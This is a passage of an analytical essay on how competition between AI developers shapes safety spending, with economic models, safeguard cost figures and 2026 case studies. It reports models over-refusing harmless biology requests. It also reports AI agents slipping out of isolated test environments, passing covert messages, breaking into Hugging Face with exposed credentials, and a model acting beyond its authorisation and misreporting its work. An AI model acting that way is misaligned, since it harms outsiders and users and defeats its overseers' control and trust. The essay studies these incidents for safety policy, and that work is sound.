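If both firms adopt the safeguard, d returns to zero and each earns t/2 again. Buyers bear the whole cost because in this model they all keep buying, though real customers might buy less. So a firm loses a lot if it adopts the safeguard alone, but nothing if its rival adopts it too.

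### What misuse safeguards cost

In the model, a safeguard that adds $1 to the cost of serving each buyer reduces profit as much as one that makes the product worth $1 less to each buyer. Developers have published some figures on both the running costs and the quality losses from safeguards.

Anthropic screens conversations with Constitutional Classifiers, programs trained on examples generated from written rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. In the newer version, a check on the model's internal activity that uses very little computing screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier examines only the suspicious ones. This adds about 1% to computing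 costs, and over a month of real traffic it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. If a developer spends $10 a month on computing for each customer (an illustrative figure), the old version adds $2.37 a month per customer and the new one about 10 cents.

Monitoring what agents do may cost more. *Exstill* (2026), a review of how developers screen traffic, reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra's outside customers for signs of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges a significant computing cost but gives no figure.

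Refusals can also be far more common than 0.05% when a new model has dangerous abilities. When a safeguard in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detects a risky request, a less capable model answers instead. When the model launched in June 2026, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers ask harder questions than most customers, and they saw it more often. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis counted it in about 8% of tasks in its main index, and another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

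Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August reduced these interventions by about 85%, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session after a further update in September.

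*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how Anthropic's models respond when asked to screen biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins, a difference that could be due to chance, but only 7% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused essentially nothing. A refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised the danger, but the comparison between Sonnet and Opus suggests that one safeguard can block buyers' harmless requests several times as often as another that protects outsiders about equally well.

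A developer that has decided to keep a safeguard can win back buyers by reducing false alarms. In the two-firm model, shrinking the quality gap from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the developer's profit by 0.15 at t = 1 but by only 0.09 at t = 0.25, where rivalry is stronger. Rivalry reduces the gain because the safeguard has put the developer behind. Still, at t = 0.25 the improvement raises profit from 0.005 to 0.094, which could keep the firm in business. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has cut false alarms by building a better classifier or just by blocking less.

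### The developer's own stake

Safety work that protects third parties without changing the product drives no buyers away, so the developer pays only for the research. Even a purely selfish developer may fund this work, because a catastrophe would impose some of its losses on the developer too.

Suppose a monopolist is worth $900 billion and a catastrophe would wipe that out (all figures are illustrative). A research finding that cuts the probability of the catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $0.9 billion to the monopolist. If three firms compete instead, price competition might reduce their combined value to $600 billion, or $200 billion each. The same finding is worth $0.2 billion to each firm. If the research costs $0.3 billion, the monopolist pays for it and none of the three competitors does, although together they would gain $0.6 billion.

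Most of the difference comes from dividing the industry among three owners. If price competition hadn't reduced the industry's total value, each firm would be worth $300 billion, and the finding would be worth exactly what it costs to each firm. Lower profits make it worth less than that. Economists similarly argue that banks have less reason to be careful when competition leaves them with less to lose.

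Even the monopolist undervalues the finding, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however much harm a disaster does. If the catastrophe would cost everyone else $10 trillion, cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10 billion to them, about eleven times what it's worth to the monopolist and 50 times what it's worth to each competitor.

For smaller accidents, rivalry can increase what a developer itself stands to lose, because customers can switch to another developer. Suppose a scandal costs a monopolist worth $900 billion only 10% of its value, or $90 billion, because few customers can do without its product. A competing firm worth $200 billion might lose half of its value, or $100 billion, to its two rivals. The smaller firm then has slightly more reason to prevent the scandal. This works only if the public can tell whose system caused the accident, and it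 doesn't apply to a catastrophe that ends every developer's business.

### Why a selfish developer might share its findings

The value of $0.2 billion to each competitor assumes that all three firms use the finding. If each firm's systems account for a third of the risk and the inventor keeps the finding secret, the probability of catastrophe falls by only a thirtieth of a percentage point, which is worth about $67 million to the inventor. Publishing the finding triples that to $0.2 billion and costs the inventor no sales. A developer therefore has a self-interested reason to publish work that reduces the risk of a shared catastrophe.

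Rivals still have to apply the findings they read about. In the example, a rival gains $67 million by applying the finding to its own systems, so it does so only if the cost is lower. Rivals would probably adopt a cheap test for hidden misbehaviour, but not a method that slowed every model down.

Even if firms share the results, they still have to decide who pays for the research. If it cost $0.3 billion, the three firms could each contribute $0.1 billion and gain $0.2 billion. If it cost $0.15 billion, any one of them would benefit from paying for it alone, but each would do better to wait for another to pay. A finding may also help rivals build more capable models, and publishing it would then cost the inventor sales.

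### Safety paid for out of profit

Some developers will do safety work that costs them more than they gain from it, because their leaders care about the people it protects outside the company. Rivalry can change how much of this work they can afford without changing how much their leaders care.

The baker's chimney filter costs £3,000 a year. During the truce she earns £10,000 in rent, so she can protect the neighbours and keep £7,000. In the price war her rent is £2,000. She may be just as kind, but the filter would leave her £1,000 short of what she needs to stay in business.

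A firm with weak rivals has money for safety work that no customer pays for, but it may not spend it that way. A baker who doesn't care about the neighbours keeps the whole £10,000. Likewise, an AI monopoly would help outsiders only if its owners wanted to help them or feared for their own business.

A developer that makes no profit spends its investors' money, so its safety budget depends on how low a return they will accept. Its rivals compete for that money too. Over time, a developer that spends heavily on safety work for outsiders' benefit also has less to reinvest and may lose ground to one that doesn't. Employees who care about safety can offset some of this by accepting lower pay. For illustration, if 100 researchers each took $50,000 a year less to work for a developer they consider careful, they would save it $5 million a year that it could spend on safety.

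### Competition for computing power and staff

Safety research needs many of the same people and computers as capability research, and rivalry makes both more valuable to capability teams. Suppose a developer has a fixed annual budget of $100 million for external-harm research, and each researcher costs $1 million a year. If developers competing on capabilities bid that cost up to $2 million, the budget pays for 50 researchers instead of 100. The escape-competition effect can therefore reduce safety research by increasing investment in capability research.

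*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but slows the firm down. Rivalry in this model means the number of firms. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

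The model also has a critical market size. Below it, firms expect to gain from AGI arriving. Above it, they expect to lose, but they race anyway. A simplified example shows how this can happen (all figures are illustrative). The first firm to build AGI earns $100 billion if nothing goes wrong. There is a 40% chance of disaster, which costs every firm $30 billion whether or not it took part in the race. With three equal firms, each expects

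0.6 × 100/3 − 0.4 × 30 = $8 billion

With six firms, the same calculation gives −$2 billion. All six would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out alone still expects to lose $12 billion from a disaster and gives up its chance of the prize, so it stays in. The critical size here is five firms. In the real model, adding firms also raises the chance of disaster, which this example holds fixed.

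In that model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical size. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three researchers work, explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety because each firm has enough to pursue both safety and speed. In a crowded race, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. It therefore matters whether competition attracts new investment or divides existing investment, and the result about adding firms covers only the second case.

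### Racing speed and the common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster competing developers move than they would if they acted together. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power goes to capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest is used to serve customers. A catastrophe caused by any developer destroys the value of all three. Moving more slowly gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous stage, but it also means more months with risky systems.

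A developer slows down by another month only if that reduces the cumulative danger by more than a certain threshold. For a developer in the race, the threshold is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly rate at which they discount future money, π is the winner's share of the industry's value, and κ measures how strongly the odds of winning depend on arriving early. Gan's baseline values are N = 3, r = 0.25%, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, which give a threshold of about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that holds everyone to the same pace, the threshold is only r, or 0.25%. The rule removes the reward for speed, because one of the three wins at any common pace. It also makes the developers take all of the danger into account, whereas a developer deciding alone counts only a third of the danger it adds.

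The table shows four cases. All the figures are Gan's except the 37 months, which follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each developer counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but each developer counts a third of the danger it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
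| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest for the prize first achieves 63 of those points, or 91%. If developers first start counting all the danger they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then achieves the last 27 points, or 39% of the total. The order matters because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to every reward for speed, including the prize. On average across the two orders, removing the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction.

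These percentages depend heavily on the assumed probability of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second, for an average of 44%. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes that racing developers put half of their computing power into research, and sets the strength of the contest to match that share. The method stops working if the probability is below about 12%, because developers would then put more than half into research even without a prize. In surveys, AI researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 5 to 10%, though Gan argues that the figure for a full-speed race should be higher.

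In Gan's model, racing cancels part of the benefit of a safety advance. If safety research became 25% more productive and developers kept their old speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, developers respond to the lower danger by raising the research share from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. Across all the improvements Gan tested, including this one, racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Sharing safety findings would still help competing developers, but less than if they didn't speed up in response. The model can't show whether rivalry raises or lowers spending on safety, because it fixes safety research at 5% in every case.

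Sharing capability findings has a different effect. Gan shows that if every developer published its capability research in full and at once, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. Speed would no longer improve anyone's chance of the prize, because nobody could get ahead. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's systems equally, so each would take the full danger into account. Instant copying removes the reward for research, which is the problem described in the 2015 patent study, but it can be useful here because outsiders may want the research slowed. Real companies, though, publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the reward. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, an effect the model leaves out.

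### When rivals hold back

Developers that share a danger don't always race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate outside their control. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. If the firms are level and only slightly ahead of safety knowledge, both can pause until it catches up. If they are further ahead, they race. Pausing is easier to sustain if the firms care about any of the harm to society.

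Fudenberg and Koh find that a race is possible even when safety progress is very fast. According to Gan's summary of their results, the firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and pausing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities. So two closely matched developers might restrain each other without a regulator if the danger is large and each can see what the other is doing.

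*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about large dangers. In its model, a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which competitors deploy a system they expect to lose money on, because a competitor who holds back suffers the catastrophe anyway and gains little if it doesn't happen. This result depends on the winner taking almost the whole prize. Companies have less reason to deploy at an expected loss if coming second in AI is still a good business, as it seems to be while several companies sell similar models. They would have more reason if the first company to automate its own research could pull permanently ahead.

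Rivalry can make companies too cautious about releasing products. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that each decide whether to release an AI system now or test it further and release it later. Releasing first wins customers, which can push both firms to release too early. But if the two systems are similar, one firm's release reveals whether the other's system is safe. When private testing is unreliable, each firm may prefer to let its rival take the risk of releasing first, so fewer firms release early than would maximise their joint profit. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. When that chance is high enough, neither would release early even if they cooperated.

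That caution has limited value for outsiders, because the cautious firm is waiting to see whether a rival's system harms the rival's customers and neighbours. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system without further harm. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but not the weights of an open model that people have already downloaded.

### Staying at the frontier

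The main argument from within the industry is that a careful developer must compete even though most of this is true. If it slowed down, less careful rivals would lead, and it would lose the revenue that pays for its safety research, access to the most advanced models to study, and much of its influence over regulators and other developers.

Gan's model gives some support to this fear. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the others reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. By Gan's formulas, the restrained developer would finish about four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from a third to about 1%. But its restraint would still cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about how rivals would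 respond. They find that if a firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.

Neither result settles whether a careful developer does more good by leading, because Gan treats all developers as equally careful. If the winner's own precautions decide how dangerous the outcome is, it matters a great deal who wins. That would justify racing only for a developer that really is more careful than its rivals, and every developer has a reason to think it is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, disputes a similar argument, that "if we don't build it, then they will".

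Suppose one developer's product in the two-firm model is worth 0.6 more to buyers than its rival's. If the developer adopts the safeguard that lowers its product's value to buyers by 0.6, the two products become equally attractive, and it keeps half the market even when t = 0.25. A developer without the lead would keep a tenth. So a capable developer can protect outsiders even when rivalry is strong enough that a weaker one would lose most of its customers by doing so.

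The lead also makes the safeguard more expensive in absolute terms, because the developer gives up the extra profit that its better model would have earned. As rivalry grows (t falls from 1 to 0.25), the safeguard's cost to the leader rises from 0.22 to 0.28, while its cost to a developer that started level falls from 0.18 to 0.12. Fiercer competition gives the leader more reason to use its advantage to win customers instead of protecting outsiders. Staying at the frontier helps outsiders only if the developer then accepts the cost of the safeguard.

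## Evidence from AI customers and developers

The models predict that competition between closely matched developers will increase safety work that customers value, but will not increase, and may even reduce, safety work that only protects outsiders. Evidence on what buyers will pay for can test the first prediction, and evidence on what developers do when protecting outsiders becomes expensive can test the second.

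### What buyers say and what they choose

The easiest way to gauge demand for AI safety is to survey managers about how much it matters to them. Managers give up nothing by answering, so they can rate safety as very important along with price, accuracy and everything else on the list. Economists usually find that people say they would pay more than they actually do. Surveys by companies that sell AI security products deserve even more doubt, because those companies choose the questions and profit from alarming answers. A manager who ranks safety first may also be thinking of leaked client files rather than a stranger using AI to build a bioweapon, and worry about leaks is a reason to pay for customer-valued work.

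A choice experiment would be more informative. Researchers could offer managers pairs of AI agents that differ in price, coding ability, how often they delete files and how well they resist misuse by strangers, and make one of the choices binding. Suppose managers will pay $30 a month instead of $20 for an agent that deletes half as many files, but won't pay even $21 for one that halves misuse by strangers (illustrative figures). They would then pay 50% more for the first feature and less than 5% more for the second, and these percentages are the inputs required to predict research effort with the car model.

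People's choices suggest that many users put other things ahead of safety. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body that tests AI models, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were much easier to jailbreak, and to hijack with planted instructions, than leading American ones. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had still risen steeply that year. Users have reason to care about hijacking because it harms them, but the models are free to download and a business can add its own checks. The downloads show that price and control outweighed safety for these users, though they may still have valued safety.

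Large buyers can also require safety testing. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI systems, those that weigh heavily in decisions about people's rights or safety, before using them. The government demands this protection for people outside the sale because it answers to them politically. But the rule covers only an agency's own use, so it doesn't reward a developer for stopping someone else from using its system in a cyberattack.

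Insurers could reward safety by charging lower premiums to businesses that use safer AI systems, but so far some have moved to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for losses from generative AI that took effect in January 2026. A business whose policy has the exclusion bears those losses itself, which gives it more reason to want a safe system. But the exclusion applies whichever system the business uses, so choosing a safer one doesn't reduce its premium.

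### Does a reputation for safety win business customers?

Anthropic's sales figures do not show whether businesses choose it for its caution or for its models' coding ability. A popular explanation of its success with businesses is that they trust it to be careful. But its models have also been very good at writing software, and Fable 5.1 beat a higher-scoring OpenAI model at it.

If reputation matters, Anthropic should also do well with customers who don't write software, such as translators or hospital administrators, even when its models are no better than its rivals' at their work. If only coding ability matters, Anthropic should have no such advantage. A developer's reputation and its coding scores also sometimes change at different times, and buyers' reactions would then show which one they were paying for.

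The events of summer 2026 make a poor test of that kind. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Buyers who cared about reputation might have moved to Anthropic. But nine days later Anthropic reported that its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another case involving an Anthropic model. Both companies then released new models in September. Even with complete sales figures, it would be hard to separate the effects of the two companies' incidents and their product launches.

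Developers can see how customers react to safeguards, so their conduct is some evidence of what customers want. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned customers that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work. ChatGPT users might have to review an action before the agent continued, while a task running through OpenAI's API would stop. OpenAI planned to reduce these interruptions, much as Anthropic cut the false alarms in Fable 5. Both companies evidently regard such safeguards as something customers put up with. Coding ability is therefore a simpler explanation of Anthropic's sales than a reputation for care, although that reputation could still decide between two models that code equally well.

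### Four possible motives

Developers' conduct is easier to observe than buyers' preferences, but a company can have several reasons to protect outsiders, and each would leave somewhat different evidence.

| Main reason | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Customers | Work concentrates on faults that buyers meet, and the developer advertises the results |
| Law | Work begins when a rule or an investigation does, at every developer it covers |
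| Own stake | Work protects the developer's secrets, reputation and market value, and grows when these are in danger |
| Conviction | Work continues when it is expensive, rivals don't match it and nobody outside can see it |

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the safeguards the company requires for models with dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or improving AI itself. It covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so the people it protects are mostly not OpenAI or its customers.

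One clause lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in that area if a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause.

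In the two-firm model, the developer with the safeguard loses customers, and a company might want the clause to avoid that. But someone who cared only about outsiders might write the same clause. Suppose, for illustration, that a safeguard prevents $50 million of expected harm when every leading model has one, and blocks $10 million worth of legitimate work. If a rival offers the same dangerous help without a safeguard, most attackers will use the rival's model, and the safeguard might prevent only $5 million of harm. Dropping it would then be better for society as well as for the developer.

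The clause allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in response to a rival but requires them to stay stronger than the rival's, which limits the damage. If every developer had this clause and obeyed it, none could lower its safeguards first or undercut the developer it was following. Only a developer without such a rule could start a race to the bottom. However, OpenAI judges for itself how much stronger its safeguards are, and a very small margin would satisfy the requirement. The clause also doesn't show that OpenAI has lowered its safeguards. A public announcement that it had used the clause would be evidence that competition had weakened them.

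### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise than OpenAI. It had committed to pause developing and releasing models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced that pledge. It separates the precautions Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from a more demanding set that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following alone.

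Anthropic gives the industry's usual reason, that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful rivals would set the pace. It adds that this hasn't happened yet. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development in two cases. The first is if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable highly capable model, and this delay would last only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and this delay would last until Anthropic's own protections are as good as theirs.

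In the two-firm model, a firm can afford a costly safeguard in these two situations, when it has a big enough lead or when its rival adopts the safeguard too. The appendix contains no promise to delay when developers are roughly level and one of them is careless. That may well be the usual case, since the leading developers are usually roughly level and Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of them.

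Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons other than competition for its new policy. It says that tests couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. It adds that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that the strongest security standard it had considered would probably need help from national security agencies. A monopolist with no careless rivals to fear would still have had the same trouble with the tests and the security standard.

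The same announcement contains evidence against a strict version of the second prediction. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which it activated in May 2025 at what it calls a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies have built similar classifiers. Few customers would have paid for any of this. The companies plausibly started out of conviction, and they now also face legal pressure, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

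However, safeguards that no customer wants are easy to neglect. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in this filtering of about eleven months, up to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. If a filter that customers valued had failed for that long, some would probably have complained.

In the LessWrong discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Some held that the company had always relied mainly on influencing policy, while others thought it would be odd to read the original pledge as conditional on rivals also delaying. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept an appendix on competitors. None of this shows whether Anthropic cut its safety research. The company dropped a costly safeguard, its promise to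 stop, but its spending on safety research could have risen in the same year.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about where a developer puts its protections comes from an incident at OpenAI. In May and June 2026 the company was training research models it didn't intend to release. The models ran as agents that were supposed to work alone, in isolated virtual computers without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents found they could leave each other messages in an internal service that stored software packages, and could make it fetch pages from the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. The security team opened an investigation the next day and had rebuilt the service by 8 July, without understanding what the agents had been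 doing.

Testing resumed, and the agents rebuilt their message board. They were working on ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for solutions elsewhere. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet and used them with previously unknown security flaws to gain control of parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

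The victims were outsiders, and OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. The test lacked the protections that customers received in products such as ChatGPT: instructions that kept the agent within limits, a second model that reviewed risky actions, and classifiers that blocked dangerous ones. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, ChatGPT's production set-up reduced a model's tendency to attack surrounding infrastructure more than 100-fold.

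This is the pattern one would expect if customers pay for restraint and outsiders don't. Part of it has an innocent explanation, since a test of what a model can do has to remove the safeguards that would make it refuse. That doesn't explain why nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning, because monitoring wouldn't have changed the test results. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company already monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, where no customer was involved either. Protection was strongest in the products, patchy in internal work and missing from this evaluation, and an ordinary lapse could also have produced that pattern.

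The outside review can't settle whether OpenAI's haste to keep up with rivals explains the earlier warning signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. The warning signs that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises fall mostly outside that week, so anyone investigating them has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account.

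Anthropic's incidents had a similar cause. A testing partner had mistakenly left an environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic relied on that environment as almost its only layer of defence. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, notes that the earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its records two days later, on 23 July, though no customer had asked for a review.

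### Pauses and reassigned staff

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one at a time. It also paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, of the latest models it meant to release. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

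OpenAI's own 2025 framework also gave it a reason to slow down, apart from the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI announced it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified adequate safeguards, though in practice OpenAI continued some smaller work under stricter controls.

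Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI paused only days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. In a simple racing model, no developer pauses alone. But OpenAI gave up little progress by pausing. The top score on Epoch AI's index has been rising about 14 points a year, so two weeks without any progress would mean losing about half a point, which is less than the uncertainty in each model's score. If the hold on the largest run began when OpenAI discovered the break-in, it lasted 39 days, equivalent to about a point and a half. A year's pause would be a much stronger test of OpenAI's conviction.

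The new monitoring may be a greater burden in the long run. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. With the same computers, a developer that has to monitor all its work at that rate can do a sixth less research than a rival that monitors nothing. The figure varies widely between kinds of work, and more efficient monitors could reduce it, as happened with Anthropic's classifiers.

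Self-interest explains these measures at least as well as conviction does. OpenAI's agents had committed what would be a crime if a person did it, and they had obtained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. Both companies were also preparing for expected stock market listings, so they had a lot to lose from a second break-in.

Anthropic's largest transfer of staff began in April, before any of these incidents came to light, as part of a security drive that took priority over other work, including research. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), roughly 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. Anthropic said it was worried that its new model, Mythos, was good enough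 to attract well-resourced attackers. Protecting a valuable model from theft mainly serves Anthropic's own interests, while privacy and reliability mainly benefit customers. Preventing theft also protects outsiders, since a thief could use a stolen model without its safeguards.

The measures that followed the July incidents were narrower. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. It also supports a verifiable agreement to slow the whole industry, as a developer would if it thought slowing down on its own was too costly.

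Neither company's measures solved the problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that in September another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions, and that OpenAI halted similar work for a second time.

### How an incident becomes a customer's problem

Before July 2026, a buyer was unlikely to learn from its own records that an AI agent might leave its assigned task to attack other computers. A public incident lets every buyer learn of this risk at once.

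Suppose a business can't tell whether the developer of its AI agents is careful or careless (all figures are illustrative). A careful developer's agents break out of their limits once in 10 million tasks, and a careless one's once in 100,000. The business runs 10,000 tasks a year, and a breakout would cost it £1 million, so it expects to lose £1,000 a year with a careful developer and £100,000 with a careless one. If it is 90% sure that its developer is careful, its expected loss is £10,900 a year, so it would pay up to £9,900 a year more for agents from a developer it knew to be careful.

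Then the news reports a breakout after customers have run a million tasks with the developer's agents. A careless developer would almost certainly have had one by then, while a careful one would have had about a 10% chance. The business should now think it 54% likely that its developer is careless. Its expected loss rises to about £54,000, and it would pay up to £53,000 for the agent known to be careful. The value of safety to this customer has increased more than fivefold, although the agents are no more dangerous than before.

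When customers value safety work, competition can encourage it, because closely matched developers stand to win customers by doing it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI published a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That OpenAI advertises its agents' restraint to customers suggests that customers value this work. However, OpenAI designed the test itself after studying that particular failure, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about other kinds of failure.

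Buyers also learn only about faults that become public. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and an agent that hid its actions well would not make the news. Incidents therefore strengthen the incentive to prevent visible, embarrassing behaviour more than the incentive to understand hidden goals. They also give developers a reason to keep quiet. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, so OpenAI could not safely have stayed silent, but developers may be able to in other cases.

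The shift also changes which safety research developers would do without outside funding.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, gave the reasons in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. According to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model acted beyond what users had authorised and, in some tests, didn't accurately report what it had done.

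Customers care about these faults, because a business doesn't want an agent that uses outside services without permission and then misreports its work. Digital Trends also reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks and less prone to "laziness", meaning that it gave up less often. Customers want that too, but the same persistence can lead an agent to exceed its limits. Jain described the balance between the two as a trade-off. A developer that cared only about sales might therefore have delayed the model, particularly two months after the Hugging Face incident.

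OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, so by cancelling the launch it lost only the extra profit that a better model would have brought in. This is Arrow's replacement effect, applied to a delay. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra on sale by mid-November, about seven weeks after it shelved the earlier version.

The case supports the first prediction only weakly, because customer demand, conviction and fear of another scandal all favored the same decision. A better test would be a model that served customers very well and endangered only other people, and GPT-6 Astra was closer to that. OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release to protect outsiders from the model's hacking ability. At launch, it restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and it accepted some lost sales as a result of these measures. But OpenAI's framework required strong safeguards, and a cyberattack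 traced to the model would have hurt the company badly.

### The figures that would help

Better evidence would start with the money, staff and computing power each developer devotes to safety each year. These figures would separate work that customers value, research that protects only outsiders, and the operation of safeguards. Counts of published papers are a poor substitute because companies choose what to publish.

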